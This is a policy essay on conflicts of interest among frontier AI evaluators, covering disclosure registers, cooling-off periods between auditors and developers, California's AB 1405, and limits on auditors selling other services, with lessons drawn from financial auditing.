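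*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) opens with a similar statement. Anthropic again had a veto and could redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. The statement also warns that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had far less access than the company has since promised to evaluators.

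The terms looked better by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a statement that describes Anthropic's right to redact non-public information and mentions no veto. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

These statements help a reader judge whether the developer softened the text, but they help much less in judging whether the authors had their own reasons to soften it. On its website, METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. So a report that mentions no conflicts could mean that the authors had none, or that METR found one and believes it dealt with it. A reader can't tell which, and has to trust METR's judgment about its own conflicts. It would be better to disclose both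 the conflict and the remedy.

Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research instead asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on results, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but the reader of a particular report can't learn from a general policy whether Apollo had to remove anyone or how much the developer paid.

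Some disclosures are easy to miss. Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, disclosed in a footnote to a forum post that she had held shares in OpenAI. She said the company offered few chances to sell and had not let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity. She has been more candid than most people in the field, but someone checking METR's independence is unlikely to look in that footnote, and it does not show what she holds today.

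Governments have started to ask for more disclosure. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum contents of an evaluation report. It asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer but does not specify which ties count.

### Friends, tokens, donors and co-authors

Financial audit rules have precise provisions for spouses, dependants and shares, but are vague about nearly everyone else, including former housemates. The SEC sometimes acts on friendships or romances under its general test of auditor independence. In 2016, Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two such cases. One partner had spent lavishly on socialising with a client's finance chief, and another auditor had been in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. The SEC described these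 as its first cases of this kind, although auditor independence rules had existed for decades.

These ties are common in frontier AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audits would have to step aside, and suggests that METR let an accounting firm review its conflicts in public. The essay calls METR hopelessly conflicted, which goes further than its evidence, since a shared office doesn't show who is close to whom and METR volunteered the information. But the admission is too vague to act on because it omits what those employees do, and a friendship with someone who wrote the risk report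 matters much more than one with someone whose job is unrelated to it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. He imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's investment. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator that their father's charity funds. The SEC's rule would prohibit this because an auditor's sibling may not control the client. If the sister were a best friend instead, no specific ban in the rule would apply.

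The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, already has a workable list of personal ties to disclose. Staff who investigate grants must list family, romantic partners, close friends, people who support them financially, past employers and mentors wherever these overlap with their grants, and update the list once a year. Apart Research, an AI safety group, requires staff to tell designated colleagues about romantic relationships that create a conflict, and managers must do so within 48 hours if they supervise the partner. Both policies let an employer reassign someone, but the disclosures are private, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

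**Free model access** is a payment in kind. METR uses "significant free tokens" (free use of AI companies' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. Tokens spent testing the developer's own model are a cost of the audit, like an accountant's desk at the client's office, but those spent on the evaluator's other research are a subsidy that the developer could withdraw. A register should therefore record the two separately, at list price.

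**Donations** are harder, because the money may pass through several intermediaries. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged on X that METR's funding goes back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable holdings include Anthropic shares. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but Protos had not checked Bass's claim. The head of Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and his wife fund, replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Gyges makes a narrower claim, that Coefficient funded a programme at the research organisation RAND that gave METR $10 million, but concedes there is no proof anyone intended the money for METR.

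METR names many of its funders on its website but does not say how much each gave. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though this ban does not mention investors. If the website had listed amounts and noted which large donors hold much of their wealth in a developer, readers could have judged the allegation for themselves in September. A register might require both disclosures only for funders who provide more than 5% of an auditor's income. It might also make the auditor ask intermediaries where their money came from.

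**Past co-authorship** is the weakest of these ties, and a register that included all of it would contain many irrelevant entries. The US National Science Foundation treats people who have written a paper together in the past 48 months as conflicted when they review each other's grant proposals. This rule works for a paper by two people, but the 2026 paper on auditing by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, some of whom may hardly know each other. For AI auditors, it would make more sense to list joint work only when the audit relies on it or when the same few people publish together repeatedly.

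### A sample entry

*The organisations and figures in this entry are hypothetical.* It separates what everyone can see from what only the registrar holds.

| Field | Public | Registrar only |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Audit of Developer A's risk report; contract signed June 1, ends November 30 | Names of unreleased models |
| Lead auditor | Full name and permanent ID number | Home address |
| Payment | $600,000 from Developer A, 12% of the auditor's yearly income; no part depends on findings | The contract |
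| Free model access | $90,000 for this audit; $160,000 for the auditor's other research | Usage records |
| Control over the report | Developer A may redact trade secrets but has no veto; the auditor may disclose redactions | Redacted passages |
| Financial interests | One of nine team members holds $100,000–$500,000 of Developer A's shares and cannot sell before March | Name, exact holding, plan for selling |
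| Past employment | Two team members worked for Developer A; the more recent left 20 months ago | Detailed duties |
| Personal ties | One employee of the auditor lives with a safety researcher at Developer A and is barred from this audit | Both names |
| Major donors | Foundation B, 18% of income; about a third of its assets are shares in Developer C | Supporting documents |
| Research ties | The lead auditor and Developer A's head of testing designed a test that this audit uses; an outside specialist is checking it | Correspondence |
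| Waivers | One, for the shareholder; a colleague without shares repeats her tests | Full reasoning |
| Last change | September 3; earlier versions remain online | Who made the change |

The rows on personal ties, research ties and waivers also list the auditor's remedy, which helps readers judge how much to discount the audit. Earlier versions need to stay online because an auditor could otherwise delete an awkward entry after the report came out. Developer A would file its own record of the fee, the free access and any job offers to the team.

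### Privacy and security

Auditors' partners and housemates have not agreed to appear in a public register. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including details of their partners. The court found that publishing the names of partners and other close people went further than fighting corruption required, and noted that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. An AI register in Europe would probably face the same objection, so the sample gives the type of tie but omits the names.

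Leaving out names gives limited protection in small organisations. At an evaluator with 35 staff, colleagues or a determined stranger could often work out who lives with whom. An auditor can accept this as a condition of the job or work on something else. To protect the partner, the registrar could use a broader description, such as "a close personal tie to a member of the safety team".

The security objection is stronger here than in accounting because people who audit frontier developers may know about unreleased models and how their makers protect them. A foreign intelligence service would want a list of those people with their debts, shareholdings and romantic relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes relationships with developers and funding among the information that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality. But METR also publishes the names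 of its technical staff, so naming a lead auditor would tell a spy little new. The greater risk is linking a named person to both a specific secret and a private weakness, which the public part of a register can avoid.

Developers also worry that a new entry might alert rivals to an upcoming model. Open Payments addresses a similar concern by letting companies delay publishing some research payments for up to four years, or until regulators approve the product. Four years is far too long in AI, where a model may be obsolete within a year. The delay also shouldn't last until a date that suits the developer, as it did with FrontierMath. The registrar could receive each entry when the parties sign the contract and publish it no later than the first public claim that relies on the auditor's work.

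## How long should people wait before moving between auditor and developer?

A cooling-off period would make a lead auditor wait before joining the developer she audited, so that a job is a less immediate reward for a favorable report. A conflict register can record such a move, but if she joins a month after signing her report, the audit is already over. Many rules also restrict people who move from the audited company to its auditor, though for different reasons.

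### Two different problems

An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to go easy on it before she leaves. After she moves, her former colleagues may trust her too readily, and she knows their methods. *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that senior managers at Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain, were able to hide a fraud from the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand because they had once worked there and knew what its auditors looked for. Similarly, a former evaluator may remember a test's private questions. If the developer trained a model on them, even by accident, a good score on that test would not be reliable evidence about the model.

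An engineer who leaves a developer to become an auditor may have to review her own work, for example if she helped build the system that monitors the developer's agents. Even if she didn't work on that system, her friends may have. She could also be biased against the developer, since some people leave after losing an argument about safety.

A waiting period helps with some of these problems more than others. It makes a job offer less tempting and gives an evaluator time to replace the test questions that a former colleague knows. But friendships and grudges may outlast any reasonable wait, and an auditor who reviews code they wrote as a developer is still reviewing their own work, even five years later.

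### Who has moved

Many of the people who built AI evaluation organizations had worked for developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she set up the team that became METR. That team began at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and it tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Christiano had been away from OpenAI for about two years by then, longer than most cooling-off rules require, but OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly with human feedback, a method he had helped develop.

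Government institutes have recruited from the same companies. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Charlotte Stix also worked at OpenAI before becoming head of AI governance at Apollo Research.

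Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction, from auditor to developer. As the first director of the US institute, she oversaw agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The institute then tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude with its British counterpart. Kelly left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced the tests, but outsiders can't rule it out. A waiting period would have protected both her and the institute from that suspicion.

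### The rules in finance and government

In the years before Enron's collapse, about a third of the largest US corporations had top executives who came from their audit firms, according to CFO magazine. Congress responded with section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

| Rule | Move | Restriction | Who bears the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 | Member of the audit team to a top executive or finance job at the client | One year | The audit firm, which can't do the audit; the person can keep the job |
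| EU Audit Directive | Auditor to senior management or the board of the client | One year; two for key partners who audit listed companies, banks or insurers | The auditor, under national law |
| US law on bank examiners | Senior examiner to a bank she examined | One year | The examiner, who risks a fine and a ban from the industry of up to five years |
| SEC independence rule | Client's employee to the audit firm | No fixed wait, but she may not influence the audit of any period in which she worked for the client | The audit firm, which loses its independence |
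| US impartiality rule for officials | Company employee to government | One year away from specific matters involving the former employer, if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality | The official, through discipline |

The one-year wait under section 206 can last longer than a year because the SEC usually requires the firm to complete one full annual audit after the person has left the team. Measuring the wait in audits would suit frontier AI, where developers may release several models in a year and a fixed number of months could cover anything from one audit to four. Under such a rule, a lead auditor might have to wait until someone else has led a complete audit of the developer.

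Section 206 allows an auditor to become the client's finance chief immediately, but the client then has to find another audit firm. This works in accounting because the firm doesn't want to lose the fees and the client doesn't want the trouble of changing auditors. But a frontier developer might be glad to change if the law or a regulator had assigned it a strict auditor, and it could do so by hiring one member of the audit team into a senior safety job. A rule for AI should therefore place some restrictions on the developer, for example by barring the new employee from any dealings with her old firm's audit.

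The rule for US officials is the most flexible. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would normally stay out of tests of OpenAI's models for a year, but she could test Google's straight away. Her agency can let her take part earlier if its need for her outweighs the doubts about her impartiality. The wait is two years if her old employer gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 when she left to join the government. The two-year wait is worth copying, because a developer could otherwise reward an employee for moving to its auditor.

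Government officials must stay out of matters involving a company while they seek a job there. After they leave, the most senior may not lobby their old agency for a year, and former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled themselves. Most can still take the job and advise their new employer behind the scenes.

### Do auditors go easy on former colleagues?

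Several studies from before or around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggest that companies' financial reports are less reliable when their former auditors work for them. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, compared US companies in 1998 and 1999 that had a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director with companies that didn't. Those with a former partner reported larger abnormal accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a company's sales and assets don't explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are adjusting the figures. These companies were also more likely than expected to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts, and less likely to narrowly miss them.

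*Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had worked for the audit firm were significantly more likely to get a clean audit opinion. In 71.3% of cases, an auditor had joined the client. In the rest, the company had hired an executive's old firm as its auditor. The effect appeared in both groups, which points to familiarity rather than favours for a future employer, because executives in the second group had not been auditing one. These companies may also simply have had better accounts.

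An experiment avoids that problem. According to the trade publication CFO, Michael Favere-Marchesi and Craig Emby of Simon Fraser University gave 140 managers at the four largest accounting firms the same file on an imaginary biotechnology company. The company's finance chief wanted to leave the value of an asset unchanged, and the evidence was mixed. When managers read that he had been a partner at their own firm until two years earlier, 35 of 46 (76%) agreed with him. When he came from a rival firm, 23 of 48 (48%) did, and when they were told nothing about his past, 39% did. The managers had only read about a former colleague and had no real friendship to protect, so the effect could be stronger in practice. It could also be weaker, because a real audit firm would have its reputation at stake. But a two-year gap didn't remove the effect in the experiment. Favere-Marchesi thought that five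 or ten years might be enough.

The evidence that recent moves are especially harmful is weaker. In a letter to the SEC, Geiger (2002) reported higher accruals at companies that hired finance staff from their current auditor. He supported the new restriction but noted that he couldn't test whether it would work. A later study by Geiger and colleagues found no significant difference in how accruals changed after such hires. A review by Bird and colleagues found that the harm found in studies of executives generally disappears when researchers look only at people hired straight from the audit firm.

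Investors do seem to care about timing. Baber, Krishnan and Zhang (2014), in *Investor perceptions of the earnings quality consequences of hiring an affiliated auditor*, studied finance executives hired before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found that share prices responded less to a company's reported earnings after it hired an executive who had recently left its auditor, but not if the executive had left longer ago. So a one-year wait may improve an audit's credibility more than its quality, and credibility is still a good reason to have a wait in frontier AI.

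Junior staff who move from an audit firm to its client may even improve audits. Bird and colleagues used online biographies of more than 63,000 accounting employees at large and mid-sized US companies to measure the share of each company's former public accountants who came from its own audit firm. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a 5.5-percentage-point drop in the probability of a misstatement, from an average of 16.7%. The link was strongest for lower-level staff and faded when the company changed auditors, which makes it less likely that auditors had simply chosen to join well-run clients. Former partners on the board's audit committee don't seem to do harm. UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni* describes a study in which companies with such a member paid lower audit fees and got audits of similar quality.

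Former auditors who work at audited companies know what an auditor needs and can provide it quickly. A former METR researcher at a developer might likewise know which logs to keep and which claims an outsider will want to check. This is a reason to reserve long waits for people with real influence over an audit or over the developer's answers to it.

### Favours or proof of skill?

People who expect to work for a company they assess have an incentive to please it by being lenient, but also to impress it by doing their job well. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes the former congressman Barney Frank, who thought it contrary to human nature for people to criticise a company they hoped would hire them. Research on credit rating agencies, whose analysts often leave to work for the companies and banks they have dealt with, partly supports his view.

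Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts about to change jobs inflated their ratings of their future employers, but the researchers found no sign that they did so for other companies. Market measures also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative. A general review of an analyst's record would probably miss this bias because it was specific to one company.

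Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found more favorable evidence on the revolving door. She studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, 67 of whom went to major investment banks, and 24,406 ratings of complex securities. Banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job rose. In their last year at Moody's, however, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate, as ProMarket reported.

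The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the general prospect of a better job makes people work harder, while a specific job close at hand tempts them to do the prospective employer a favour. Rules should target only the second incentive, by banning job talks during an audit and checking the work of anyone who leaves soon afterwards.

In a 2015 study, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher than their colleagues, though there were signs of favour-seeking among those based in Washington. But law firms profit from knowing how a tough regulator thinks, whereas an AI auditor's most likely future employer is the company she is auditing. Her position is therefore closer to that of the analysts in the first study.

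Developers value people who can find faults in their models, so an evaluator who discovers a way around a safeguard has done useful work and improved her chances of being hired. Concluding that the company misled its board or should delay a release is less likely to help her. She could also show her skill by telling the developer about every flaw in private while softening the public report. The incentive to look skilful therefore protects technical testing better than it protects the overall conclusion, which the lead auditor signs.

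When an analyst leaves a US credit rating agency for a company she helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must review her work for signs of a conflict and correct the rating if necessary. An AI evaluator could similarly ask a colleague from another team to review a departing auditor's notes, especially any findings that became milder between the first and last drafts. This would take a few days of work and would not prevent anyone from taking a job.

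### How California dropped its hiring ban

California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The version that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit. In April, amendments also barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The aim was to "further restrict the revolving door", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). In July, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described both rules as a way to prevent collusion.

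The bill had to state that its hiring ban would apply regardless of California's unusual law on non-compete agreements. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly any contract that stops people from working in a lawful profession. In the leading case, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had made a tax manager, Raymond Edwards, agree not to work for certain clients for 18 months after leaving. The state's Supreme Court held in 2008 that the agreement was invalid.

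The bill stalled in August 2025. The text collected in March 2026 for AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) still contained both rules. On August 25, 2026, the Senate amended the bill heavily and removed the 12-month hiring ban. Both chambers passed it five days later, and the governor signed it on September 9 as Chapter 178 of the 2026 statutes.

The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has two narrower rules on jobs:

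- While taking part in an audit, a person may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company.
- An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, she worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

The second rule is narrower than the 2025 draft, which covered any job at the company. An engineer who trained a developer's models would have to wait a year before auditing that training, but a former salesperson could start at once. The rule may also allow an audit by someone who worked on a different part of the company's safety programme, even if all her friends worked on the part she is auditing. A separate clause, with no time limit, bars auditors from evaluating systems they materially designed or operated for the company.

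The first rule applies only until the audit ends, so an auditor could sign her report on Friday and open job talks with the developer on Monday. It would be hard to prove that they had an understanding before then, since a friendly remark over lunch may be enough to create one. Licensed accountants count as meeting both rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

The public record contains no explanation of why the hiring ban was removed. The summary of Senate amendments before the Assembly's final vote listed a later start date, an exemption for accountants and new powers of investigation, but not the ban's removal. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology and business groups opposed it. Any of them might have disliked the ban, but that isn't evidence that they had it removed.

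Some people still think the ban is law. The Bakersfield television station KERO reported that companies can't hire their auditors for 12 months after an audit. A law firm's summary on Mondaq correctly describes the 12-month rule for former staff and doesn't mention a hiring ban. An evaluator that relied on the television report might turn down staff for no reason, or wrongly assure the public that its people can't leave for a developer.

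The ban could return, because AB 1405 lets the state's Government Operations Agency adopt further independence standards for auditors, and these might include a waiting period. But the enacted law no longer has the clause that set aside section 16600, so someone would probably challenge a rule that kept people from taking a job.

Evaluators in California can't easily fill the gap themselves. A contract that stopped METR's staff from joining Anthropic for a year after leaving would almost certainly be void. A promise by Anthropic not to hire them would also be legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff, and some of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. A narrow promise linked to one audit might be lawful, but an evaluator would want a lawyer's advice before relying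 on it.

### One move under three rules

*This example is hypothetical and assumes that all three rules cover AI audits.* A lead auditor finishes an audit of Developer A on June 30. The next day, Developer A invites her to become its head of safety testing, starting September 1. Her firm is due to start another audit of Developer A in January.

| Rule | Can she start in September? | Can her old firm do the January audit? | Who bears the cost |
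|---|---|---|---|
| Section 206 | Yes | No | The firm loses a client; the developer has to find another auditor |
| EU Audit Directive, two years for a key partner | No | Yes, with a new lead | The auditor loses two years at the new job |
| California's AB 1405 | Yes, if talks began after the audit | Probably | Readers of the January audit, who have to trust that her old team will challenge her |

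The American rule would protect the January audit but not the one she has just finished. In frontier AI, it might also leave the developer with no qualified auditor, or with a less demanding one. The European rule gives her the least reason to be lenient in June, because the reward is two years away and the developer may have filled the job by then. The effect of California's rule depends almost entirely on when the talks began. The agency could still object to the January audit, because AB 1405 also bans any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity. The agency hasn't yet said whether a relationship with a former boss counts.

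A combination would work better than any of the three alone. The auditor would report any approach from the developer within a few days and leave the audit if she wanted to pursue it. Someone else would review her recent work. She would then wait a year before joining the developer, and her old firm could continue with a new lead as long as she stayed out of its next audit.

### How long, and who pays?

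No study shows that 12 months is the right wait. The experiment with accountants suggests that two years is too short to undo familiarity, while the research on rating analysts suggests that they grant favours mostly in the last year before a move. A year is a reasonable compromise for lead auditors and others who can change an audit's conclusions. Junior testers need only the ban on job talks and a review of their work.

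For people who join an auditor from a developer, what they audit matters more than how long ago they left. Nobody should audit work they helped to produce. For most staff, waiting a year before auditing their former employer's other work seems enough, though two years would be safer before leading such an audit. They can audit other developers in the meantime, although they may know secrets that they have to keep from their former employer's rivals.

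Longer waits would make it harder for evaluators to recruit. Evaluators compete with developers for the same people, and developers can offer shares and much higher salaries. A young researcher may join an evaluator partly because it could lead to a better-paid job at a developer, and Kempf's results suggest that this ambition can make people more careful. A strict ban might drive away ambitious researchers and have no effect on people who never planned to leave.

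Someone has to pay auditors during the waiting period. Suppose an evaluator loses two lead auditors a year to developers, and each earns $250,000. Paying both for a year would cost $500,000, most of the $600,000 fee in the sample register entry, which a small non-profit would find hard to afford. The auditors could do some useful work in that time, such as training recruits or building tools, but they couldn't audit their future employer or its competitors.

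The developer can easily afford to pay an auditor during the waiting period, but it should not pay her directly. An auditor who knew that the developer would pay for her year off and then hire her would have even more reason to please it. A job offer that included shares at today's price would also give her a stake in the developer while she still worked for the evaluator. Developers could instead pay into a common fund before anyone knew which auditors would use it. The fund would pay each auditor a fixed amount based on her last salary. Norway does something similar with public money for departing politicians. An independent board can bar them from a new job for up to six months, during which they receive their old pay.

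## What else may an auditor sell to the developer it audits?

An auditing firm can have a conflict of interest if it sells other services to the developer while auditing it. A waiting period does not prevent this, because it only limits how soon after an audit an auditor can join the developer. The best-known example of an auditor selling other services to a company it audits is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for advising it.

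### Andersen's two jobs at Enron

Andersen's consulting fees from Enron first exceeded its audit fees in 1999, according to a U.S. Senate investigation published in July 2002. The firm also did extensive internal auditing for Enron and helped design its most complex deals. Enron called the arrangement "an integrated audit", and most of its directors saw no problem with it. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, thought Enron benefited from Andersen's day-to-day involvement.

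Those deals included the Raptors, a group of companies meant to protect Enron against losses on its investments. A real hedge passes the risk to somebody else, but the Raptors had little to pay with except Enron's own shares, so the protection depended on Enron's share price. Andersen advised on the Raptors throughout and billed about $1.3 million for the work. In the autumn of 2001, it concluded that the accounting method it had advocated for them broke the rules. The correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and the company was bankrupt within two months.

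An inquiry by Enron's board found that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) reported that a senior Andersen partner dismissed the inquiry as "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from the directors. The objection to self-review also applied to Andersen's audit of the Raptors.

Andersen's advice to Enron on the Raptors is a clearer problem than its consulting fees. An Andersen auditor who criticised those deals would have been criticising colleagues who had helped to design them. Enron doesn't prove that consulting money biases auditors, because the audit fee alone gave Andersen a good reason to keep Enron happy. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was not yet enough information to say whether the consulting fees had influenced Andersen's judgment.

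### Banned services

In 2002 Congress banned audit firms from selling certain services to a listed company while they audit it. The list in section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, now part of the US Code's *Audit requirements* (2019), covers:

- bookkeeping;
- designing or installing financial information systems;
- valuations and fairness opinions;
- actuarial work;
- internal auditing;
- management functions and human resources;
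- broking, investment advice and investment banking;
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit.

The PCAOB can add to the list. Tax advice remains legal if the client's audit committee approves it. For several of the banned services, including systems design and internal auditing, the SEC makes an exception if the auditor will clearly not have to audit the results. This exception shows that the list is mainly meant to stop auditors from checking their own work.

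Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has a similar list for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, and also bans most tax advice. It is stricter about designing a client's internal controls over financial information, which it also bans in the year before the audited period. An auditor's sister firms may sell some banned services to the client's subsidiaries outside the EU if the auditor can show that its independence is unaffected. But according to KPMG (2015), they may never take part in the subsidiaries' management decisions, keep their books, or design their internal controls. The equivalents in frontier AI would be deciding whether to release a model, writing the developer's risk report, and building its safeguards.

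A list of banned services is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge how much harm a particular contract does, but it goes out of date. A list for AI auditors written in 2023 might well have left out training environments, the simulated tasks developers now use to train their agents. A regulator would therefore need the power to add services to the list, as the PCAOB has.

### Fee caps

The EU also caps fees for the non-audit services it allows. If an auditor has sold a client such services for three or more consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the client's average audit fee over the last three years. Jaceczko (2026) explains in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* how Poland applies the cap. Fees for auditing the client's parent and subsidiaries count towards the average. The cap excludes services required by law, but not those that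 investors merely expect.

*This example is hypothetical.* An auditor charges a developer $500,000, $600,000 and $700,000 for audits in three successive years, and sells it other services in each of those years. The average audit fee is $600,000, so in the fourth year the auditor can sell the developer up to $420,000 of other services. If the developer wants $250,000 of red-teaming (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) and $300,000 of staff training, it has to buy at least $130,000 of these services elsewhere.

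The cap would have done some good at Enron but would not have prevented the main problem. If Andersen's audit fee had averaged $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, and Enron would have had to take at least $9.5 million of its $27 million in consulting to another firm. But Enron could still have bought Andersen's advice on LJM and Chewco, partnerships at the centre of the scandal, because Andersen charged only $5.7 million for it, less than a third of the cap.

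The EU's cap in its current form would also work badly for frontier AI. It doesn't apply for the first three years, in which a developer may release several generations of models, and a year in which the auditor sells no other services restarts that period. The cap is based on the audit fee, so raising the fee lets the auditor sell more consulting, while an evaluator that audits for free, as METR does, would have a cap of zero.

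Each firm calculates its cap separately, and Jaceczko notes that services from other firms in the same network don't count toward it. This would be a serious gap for Faculty, Accenture's AI business, because a cap on Faculty alone would ignore anything the rest of Accenture sold to Anthropic.

Still, companies seem to respond to the cap. Of 234 audited companies that were over it in 2015, before it applied, more than half had cut their fees for other services below it by 2018, according to ECMI, a research institute in Brussels. Regulators can also make exceptions. Poland's can exempt a firm for up to two years after considering the threats to its independence and any extra safeguards.

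### Approval by the client's directors

In the United States, the client's audit committee must approve any permitted service in advance, and the company must tell its investors. Europe has a similar rule, and the version of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) that Britain kept after Brexit requires the committee to properly assess the threats to independence, and the safeguards against them, before approving a service.

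Enron had an audit committee too, and it formally reviewed Andersen's independence every year, but its members hardly ever spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. At a Senate hearing, the committee's chair, Robert Jaedicke, was asked whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that". Lord Wakeham, a committee member who worried that Andersen was too close to management, received $72,000 from Enron in 2000 for consulting. Since 2002, members of a listed company's audit committee have not been allowed to take such fees.

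Board approval of an auditor's extra work works best alongside a list of banned services, because directors who want a smooth product launch may see that work as a convenience, as Enron's directors did. At a frontier developer, the independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for could decide whether to approve the work. The developer and the auditor should have to record each approval in a public conflict register, with the price and the reason.

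### Certifiers and cybersecurity assessors

Two other fields are closer to AI auditing than accounting is, because their auditors also check an organisation's systems and practices.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from selling management-system consulting to anyone. It applies to accredited certifiers under ISO 42001, the AI management standard under which Schellman certified Anthropic. If a related company has advised a client, the certifier should wait at least two years after that work ends before certifying the client's system. Individual auditors who have advised a client should wait just as long before auditing it. Giving general information doesn't count as consulting, so a certifier can teach a public course on what ISO 42001 requires but can't write a client's procedures.

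The US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification programme, CMMC, imposes a longer ban. Contractors that handle sensitive information may need an outside assessor to certify their security. The eCFR's *Accreditation Body* section requires the programme's code of conduct to bar people and firms from taking part in an organisation's assessment if they helped it prepare for one within the previous three years. They can still advise other contractors. According to the eCFR, certified professionals may also advise some clients and join assessments of others, provided that a more senior assessor makes all the final decisions.

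The defence model suits frontier AI better because a small evaluator may need income from both auditing and consulting, whereas certifiers have enough potential clients to do without consulting. But even the defence bar is hard to copy when there are only a few developers. If there were five and an evaluator advised a different one each year, a three-year bar would leave it at most two to audit at any time.

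For AI, the length of the bar should depend on how long the developer uses the work. A three-year bar on auditing the developer's current tests achieves little if the evaluator built a test that the developer stopped using after eight months, and it is too short if the developer still relies on the test after five years.

### Do other services make audits worse?

Researchers have studied this question mainly in accounting, and their results conflict. US companies began publishing what they paid their auditors for other services in early 2001. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used these figures in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. They found that companies paying higher fees for other services tended to have larger abnormal accruals and profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, both signs of adjusted accounts. Companies paying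 higher audit fees tended to show fewer of these signs. Share prices also fell slightly on the day companies disclosed high fees for other services. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the researchers considered this "modest evidence" that investors saw a risk.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, looked instead at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Clients don't want these warnings, so an auditor afraid of losing business should issue fewer. They found no significant link between the warnings and fees of any kind, and suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain from pleasing the client.

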